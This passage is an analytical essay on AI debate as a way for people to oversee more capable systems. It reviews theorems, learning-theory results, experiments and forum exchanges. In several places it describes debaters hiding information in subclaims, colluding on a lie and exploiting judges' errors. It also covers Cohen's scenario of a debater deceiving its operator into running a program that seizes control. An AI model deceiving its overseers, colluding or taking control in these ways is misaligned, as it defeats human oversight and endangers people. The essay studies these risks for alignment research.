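Even a complete solution to obfuscated arguments would meet only one of the conditions in the UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch, which Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving released in May 2025, about a month before the new protocol. Another condition is good human input, which prover-estimator debate does little to ensure. In the protocol's last round, people judge whether Bob's probability was right, so if they are consistently mistaken about some narrow claim, the protocol rewards Alice for agreeing with them.

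Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two problems for future work, such systematic errors and the possibility that debaters could hide information in the subclaims, whose wording Alice chooses. They see their protocol as a contribution to the theoretical side of the safety case, which they say "has a lot more holes to fill".

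## Does a winning honest strategy mean that training will find it?

Theorem 1 describes a game between debaters who know how the judge H responds to every possible exchange of statements and always choose the best move. But Irving and colleagues proposed a way of training AI systems that start out playing badly. In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues made this difference their main complaint about the theory of debate. People who cannot work out an answer themselves need both a way to check that a trained system gets it right and a training process that produces such a system. Lechner and colleagues think theorists have concentrated on the checking and largely ignored the training.

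The complaint is fair, and it applies to most of the later protocols too. Doubly-efficient debate guarantees that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, but this only helps if training produces an honest debater. In 2018, Irving and colleagues only hoped that ordinary machine learning would find something close to the equilibrium. In the UK institute's safety case sketch, Hilton and colleagues, including Irving, list "exploration guarantees" as a requirement separate from debate itself. In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions whose results are still unknown, and a system that never tries an honest line of argument cannot learn that it would have won.

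### Circling an equilibrium

A game can have an equilibrium that its players never reach. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose moves at random with equal probability. But suppose each player always picks the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. If both start with rock, they both play paper next, then scissors, then rock again, and so on forever. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that debaters might do something similar, by learning honesty and then forgetting how to catch lies.

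In this cycle, though, each player makes each move a third of the time, so their average play is the equilibrium. More generally, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the single best move every time.

The standard ways of keeping regret low require a score for every possible move, which is infeasible when a move can be any sentence. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible sentences of 1,000 bits. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume that each player has an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. (The oracle in doubly-efficient debate instead supplies human judgements.) Even perfect best replies are not enough, because earlier work had shown that an efficient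 method may still have regret on the order of the square root of the number of moves. Here that is about 10¹⁵⁰, so average regret might not become small in any feasible number of games.

Adding random noise to the rewards before the oracle chooses solves this problem. Over T games with N possible moves, total regret is then at most on the order of

√(T ln N)

With 1,000-bit sentences, ln N is about 693. If we ignore the constant, about 69,000 games bring the average regret down to 0.1, with each game scored from 0 to 1.

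This method dates from 2005. A new theorem by Xinyi Chen and colleagues controls a second kind of regret at the same time, which matters in games that aren't zero-sum. As they acknowledge, debate is mostly zero-sum, so the older result is enough for it.

The result partly answers the worry about cycles. The average of play settles down, but the newest version of a debater could still be cycling, so a user might have to consult a random mixture of past versions. The theorem also leaves the hardest task, finding the best of 10³⁰¹ replies, to the oracle and counts it as a single step. The best reply to a lie is often the one that exposes it, and when the lie is an obfuscated argument, no feasible search finds that reply. The theorem therefore shows how debaters that can find the best replies could reach an equilibrium, but not whether training can produce such debaters.

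Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment, in which GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge. They did not train the debaters. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, and the debaters tried to do better in the next. In one version, each debater saw these probabilities with a random error added, typically about 20 percentage points, and chose its words partly at random. The judge picked the right answer more often than without the noise (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tried three noisy versions and used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only.

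Lechner and colleagues object that in this model the oracle already has access to the payoffs. The debaters never have to find out what convinces the judge, and the model assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct. They raise the same objection to a 2025 paper by Gon Buzaglo, Noah Golowich and Elad Hazan.

### Computing power or knowledge?

Lechner and colleagues also think that the complexity argument is mistaken about what AI systems will be better at than people. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard model of a computer, perhaps a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physically possible computer. An AI system is still such a computer, however capable it becomes, so it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP, let alone those of PSPACE-hard ones. Some systems do seem to solve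 NP-hard problems, and Lechner and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They think such a system succeeds because it has learned which cases occur in nature, and that AI's advantage over people is mostly learned knowledge.

The thesis establishes this only if one also assumes that quantum computers cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. With that assumption, the argument is a good reason not to treat PSPACE as a forecast of what future systems will do, but a weaker reason to think that their advantage over people will be knowledge. A calculation with a trillion easy steps can lie well within P, yet it is routine for a computer and impossible for a person. Doubly-efficient debate deals with that kind of advantage. Lechner and colleagues get more direct support from the experience of Barnes and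 Christiano, who found that the hardest knowledge to defend in a debate was a rule of thumb learned from a large amount of data.

### Learning what convinces the judge

In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. A debater called the Proposer gives a yes-or-no answer and defends it, and a Responder argues against it. The judge then announces which answer the debate supports. The debaters have a list of possible judges but don't know which one they face. With any judge on the list, optimal debaters would reach a definite answer to each question, and the answers they would reach with the real judge are the true ones. The debaters see only the verdicts, not the true answers. Their score is the number of times the Proposer opens with a wrong answer.

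In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly, and the Proposer can use either of two arguments. One is conclusive, so the judge gives the right answer whatever the Responder says. The other is weak, and the judge just repeats the Responder's answer. The Proposer doesn't know the right answer or which argument is conclusive, so it has four combinations of answer and argument to try, and it keeps using each one until it loses. If the Responder always objects, the Proposer loses 1.5 times on average before it finds the right combination. If the Responder always agrees, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument keeps winning and never switches. This happens a quarter of the time, so on average at least 25 of every 100 answers are wrong.

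A Responder might agree with everything because Lechner and colleagues, at this stage, judge success by the worst possible result. A Responder loses every round against a perfect Proposer whatever it does, so by this standard no way of playing is better than any other. They suggest counting only the Responder's losses in rounds it could have won, which they call its regret. They then prove that the number of wrong answers can't exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

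This correction is useful to theorists, but it does little to weaken the 2018 proposal, because the proposal rewards a debater each time it wins. In the example, objecting wins whenever the Responder can win at all, so ordinary training would tend to favour it.

Lechner and colleagues also claim that opposition between the debaters can itself prevent learning. In their example, nearly all the questions are numbered, and both debaters know that the right answer to these is "no". They don't know the answer to the one special question, but the judge always answers it correctly, whatever they argue. On each numbered question, the Proposer must guess which of two arguments will convince the judge. If it guesses wrong, the Responder can get a false verdict of "yes".

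Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, because they answer "no" to every numbered question and the judge tells them the answer to the special question the first time it comes up. A Proposer with an opponent may do much worse. If every question is a new numbered one, it has to guess each time and can't avoid losing half of its debates, so half is the best possible worst-case result. A Proposer that also guesses on the special question every time, ignoring what the judge has already told it, still loses half of its debates at worst, so it counts as optimal too. If the special question then comes up 100 times in a row, this Proposer gives about 50 wrong answers.

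In their introduction, Lechner and colleagues write that learning is "impossible" for opposed debaters in such cases, but their theorem is weaker than that. A Proposer that remembers the answer to the special question has the same worst case and makes at most one mistake on that question, so opposed debaters can succeed here too. The problem in the example comes from choosing strategies by their worst case alone, which ignores how well a debater does when the questions are easier.

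Cooperating debaters aim to give as few wrong answers as possible, but training can't reward them for this because nobody in the model sees which answers are wrong. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had rejected a shared reward because two debaters could agree on a lie. The results for cooperating debaters are best read as results about a learning procedure that people design and control. They are less informative about two AI systems that might have picked up their own goals in training.

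### What a few bad verdicts cost

Lechner and colleagues can calculate exactly how hard a learning problem is for cooperating debaters. They imagine an environment that chooses every question and verdict to cause as many mistakes as possible, as long as some judge on the list could have given all of the verdicts. The debate learning dimension, d, is the number of mistakes this environment can force on the best debaters that don't use randomness. The debaters never see the right answers, so for each judge they haven't ruled out, they have to count the mistakes they would have made so far if that judge were the real one.

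This example, based on one of their proofs, has d = 5. The same question comes up repeatedly. Either the answer is "no", or it is "yes" and exactly one of 20 arguments will convince the judge. The two debaters can each make one argument per debate, so ten debates are enough to test all 20. If the debaters alternate between answering "yes" and "no" in these debates, they are wrong five times and then know the answer.

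Now suppose that the judge makes k = 3 errors, and each time overlooks the decisive argument. The debaters have to test every pair of arguments four times to be sure of finding it. That takes up to 40 debates, and they can be wrong 20 times. In general, this method takes up to 2d(k + 1) debates and gives up to d(k + 1) wrong answers:

| Times the judge overlooks the decisive argument | Debates to test all 20 arguments | Most wrong answers |
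|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 110 | 55 |

Cleverer debaters can't do much better. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and so are the 20 arguments. With three errors, even the best debaters are wrong on average in just over a quarter of the 40 debates, although the judge was wrong in at most three.

In their proof, Lechner and colleagues give a higher minimum of kd − 1/4, which is 14.75 here, but this is slightly too high. Debaters who test each pair four times, and answer "no" until the judge first says "yes", are wrong only 11 times on average. The slip changes the constant in the bound but not the main result that k errors can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d.

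Lechner and colleagues also prove that the damage needn't grow faster than this. Their method runs 4k copies of the learner that does best when the judge makes no errors, and answers by majority vote. One copy, chosen at random, conducts each debate and learns from the verdict, so k errors can mislead at most k copies. The average number of mistakes is then at most 16kd, which is 240 in the example.

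In ordinary online learning, the learner makes a guess and then receives a label, which is usually correct. If k of the labels are wrong, the learner makes about k mistakes, plus a number that grows more slowly than k. Over time, its error rate approaches that of the labels, but a system that learns from debate may never get that close.

A second example shows how the judge's verdicts can become worthless. For each new question there are four possible pairs of arguments, and the judge gives the right verdict after three of them. Debaters who argue at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the judge also gets a random third of the questions wrong whatever the debaters say, the verdict is right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, which is no better than a coin toss. Half of the debaters' answers will then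 be wrong for as long as they continue.

How worrying this is depends on which mistakes people make. In the example with 20 arguments, every error falls on the one argument that matters. If the judge overlooked that argument at random one time in ten, she would miss it three times in a row only once in a thousand. But judges who can't follow a certain kind of argument may reject it every time, and in Google DeepMind's experiments a judge often failed to use a correct rebuttal. However, language models begin debate training with some idea of what persuades people, so they don't have to try arguments blindly.

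### Debaters trained by self-play

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael of New York University tested the learning question in practice in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained language models to debate questions about long texts, using data from debates the models held against themselves. The judges, also language models, answered more accurately when they judged models optimised to win. The team also trained consultants to persuade a judge with no opponent present, and found no such improvement. When they compared the arguments, they found signs that debate training had produced stronger and more informative ones.

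This is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Lechner and colleagues' results, because training debaters to win made fallible judges more accurate. Lechner and colleagues mention one difference that may have helped. The judge in their model says only yes or no, while Arnesen's team used a score for how strongly the debate supported an answer, which gives a debater more to learn from.

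An improvement in the judge's accuracy falls well short of showing that training reaches an equilibrium. It also doesn't show that the system's opening answers are true, which the 2018 proposal needs. Kovařík's digit experiment and the 2026 paper on weak judges and stronger models come closer to testing this, because both use debate to train or reward a system's answers.

### Winning by other means

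In *The “AI Debate” Debate* (2020), Michael Cohen doubted that a very capable system would try to win only through what it said about the question. He argued that each debater stands to gain from deceiving the human operator into running a harmful program. The program could seize control of the world, take over the operator's role and declare that debater the winner.

Cohen thought the danger depended on how far ahead the system plans. A chatbot optimizing only for the operator's next reply would probably never construct such a scheme, but one that plans over many replies might. He suggested starting with short debates and lengthening them only until they become useful. He admitted that some topics, such as how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AI, could become dangerous sooner than others.

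Giving each debater an opponent did not reassure him much. He compared the debaters to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. Their shots may sometimes collide, but if both keep shooting, one of them will probably score. He preferred to seal the judge in a room and end the debate when she leaves, so that any code she runs afterwards cannot affect the result. He thought people could deal with poor judging by trial and error once that danger was gone.

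The main reply, evidently from Christiano, was that a safe system is of little use if its answers are weak. People need honest answers about as good as those a malicious system could produce, because otherwise they can't detect such a system or protect themselves from it. This includes a system they are training themselves, since debate relies on honest debaters to guide training. He added that if your own AI could easily kill you to win a debate, someone else's AI had probably already killed you for your money. Cohen answered that the leading projects might be months ahead of everyone else, and that during that time their own system would be the main danger and careful control over it could decide the outcome.

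Another commenter argued that even a system that optimizes only for the next reply could be dangerous if it can write messages of any length, because a long message might contain a whole program. Cohen had meant a system that prints one word at a time, and both agreed that such a system would be useless if it looked only one reply ahead.

Cohen's objection falls outside the complexity argument. In Theorem 1, a debater's statements serve only as input to H, so the debater can't seize the computer. Training, however, rewards whatever leads to a favourable verdict, and we can't tell from the theorem whether honest argument would be the easiest way to get one. Irving and colleagues had listed attacks on the judge and the software among their worries in 2018. Christiano's reply doesn't rely on complexity theory either.

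### How hard can a system search for arguments?

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Richard Ngo (2021) strongly defended the complexity argument's central intuition. He had once thought debate impractical because debates between people are so poor at reaching the truth, but the 2018 paper's comparison with Go changed his mind. He came to think that a judge can learn about other lines of argument from a single one only if the debaters are far better at arguing than people are. He suggested imagining a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every statement. It would then be reasonable to treat even a small mistake as a deliberate lie and make whoever made it lose. An honest debater would sometimes lose through bad luck, but one could run the debate many times.

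Ngo was also less discouraged than Barnes by obfuscated arguments. The physics problems in her team's experiments sometimes confuse even people with physics doctorates, so they are weak evidence about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. Her debaters also couldn't make predictions and test them, and Ngo considered such testing the main reason that science succeeded where centuries of verbal argument had failed. He added that to prevent a disaster, debate only needs to be reliable enough to detect catastrophes, which should be easier than finding the truth about everything.

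He was more doubtful about training. One of his tests for a safety method was whether it works on a system that acquired unsafe traits in earlier training. He compared removing those traits to removing a person's survival instinct. He wasn't convinced that debate could do it, though he didn't think any other method could either.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected to the comparison with Go. People know the rules of Go exactly and can score a finished game, so they only need help searching the tree of possible games. He doubted that people know the rules of good moral argument in the same way. If debaters can exploit weaknesses in human judgement, he argued, the search will find those weaknesses. If people repaired them first, the repairs would be what achieved alignment, and debate would only be a sophisticated search for things people approve of. Another commenter suggested limiting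 debate to physics and mathematics. Steiner thought this might help, but that it would still depend on how bad people are at judging arguments.

Steiner's point applies directly to the PSPACE result, in which H serves as the rules and the scoring and is always right, so giving the debaters more computing power can only help. If the judge makes mistakes, more computing power can also help the debaters find those mistakes.

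Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could destroy humanity, made this into a general argument in his reply to Ngo. He imagined a system that searches for the sentence a person will rate highest on a scale from 1 to 100. He expected people's ability to recognise good arguments to fail against such a powerful search, because it evolved against persuasion by other people. In his statistical example, a rating is the sum of a sentence's true value and an independent error, which follow bell curves around zero with variances of 1 and 10 respectively. Sentences rated 11 then have an average true value of only 1, and the other 10 points are error. He expected worse in reality, because people misjudge some kinds of sentence far more than others, and a wide search tends to find those.

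Yudkowsky's system has no opponent, so his example resembles consultancy more than debate. In a debate, an equally capable system tries to expose the error. This protects the judge only if her mistake doesn't also lead her to reject the correction. In experiments, more persuasive consultants misled judges while more persuasive debaters helped them, which suggests that an opponent can make a difference, at least with today's language models.

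Ngo replied that he thought he agreed with all of this, and that it was one reason to value debate. He hoped debate would raise the complexity of the arguments people can judge reliably. It would fail eventually, but perhaps only after people had used it to find a more scalable solution to alignment. He had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified. Another commenter, William_S, pointed out that a system has little opportunity to manipulate someone who checks a mathematical proof one step at a time, without seeing the other steps. He thought debate might work on other questions if people could split arguments in the same way, as OpenAI's team had been trying to do.

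Yudkowsky and Irving took up the subject in person in August 2026, in a 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs they expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, which he expected to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement. They then discussed how Irving's new organisation, Resolution, hopes to make a difference, before discussing scalable oversight in depth. Yudkowsky's opening claim was about institutions as well as methods, so even a proof that debate training works would not settle it.
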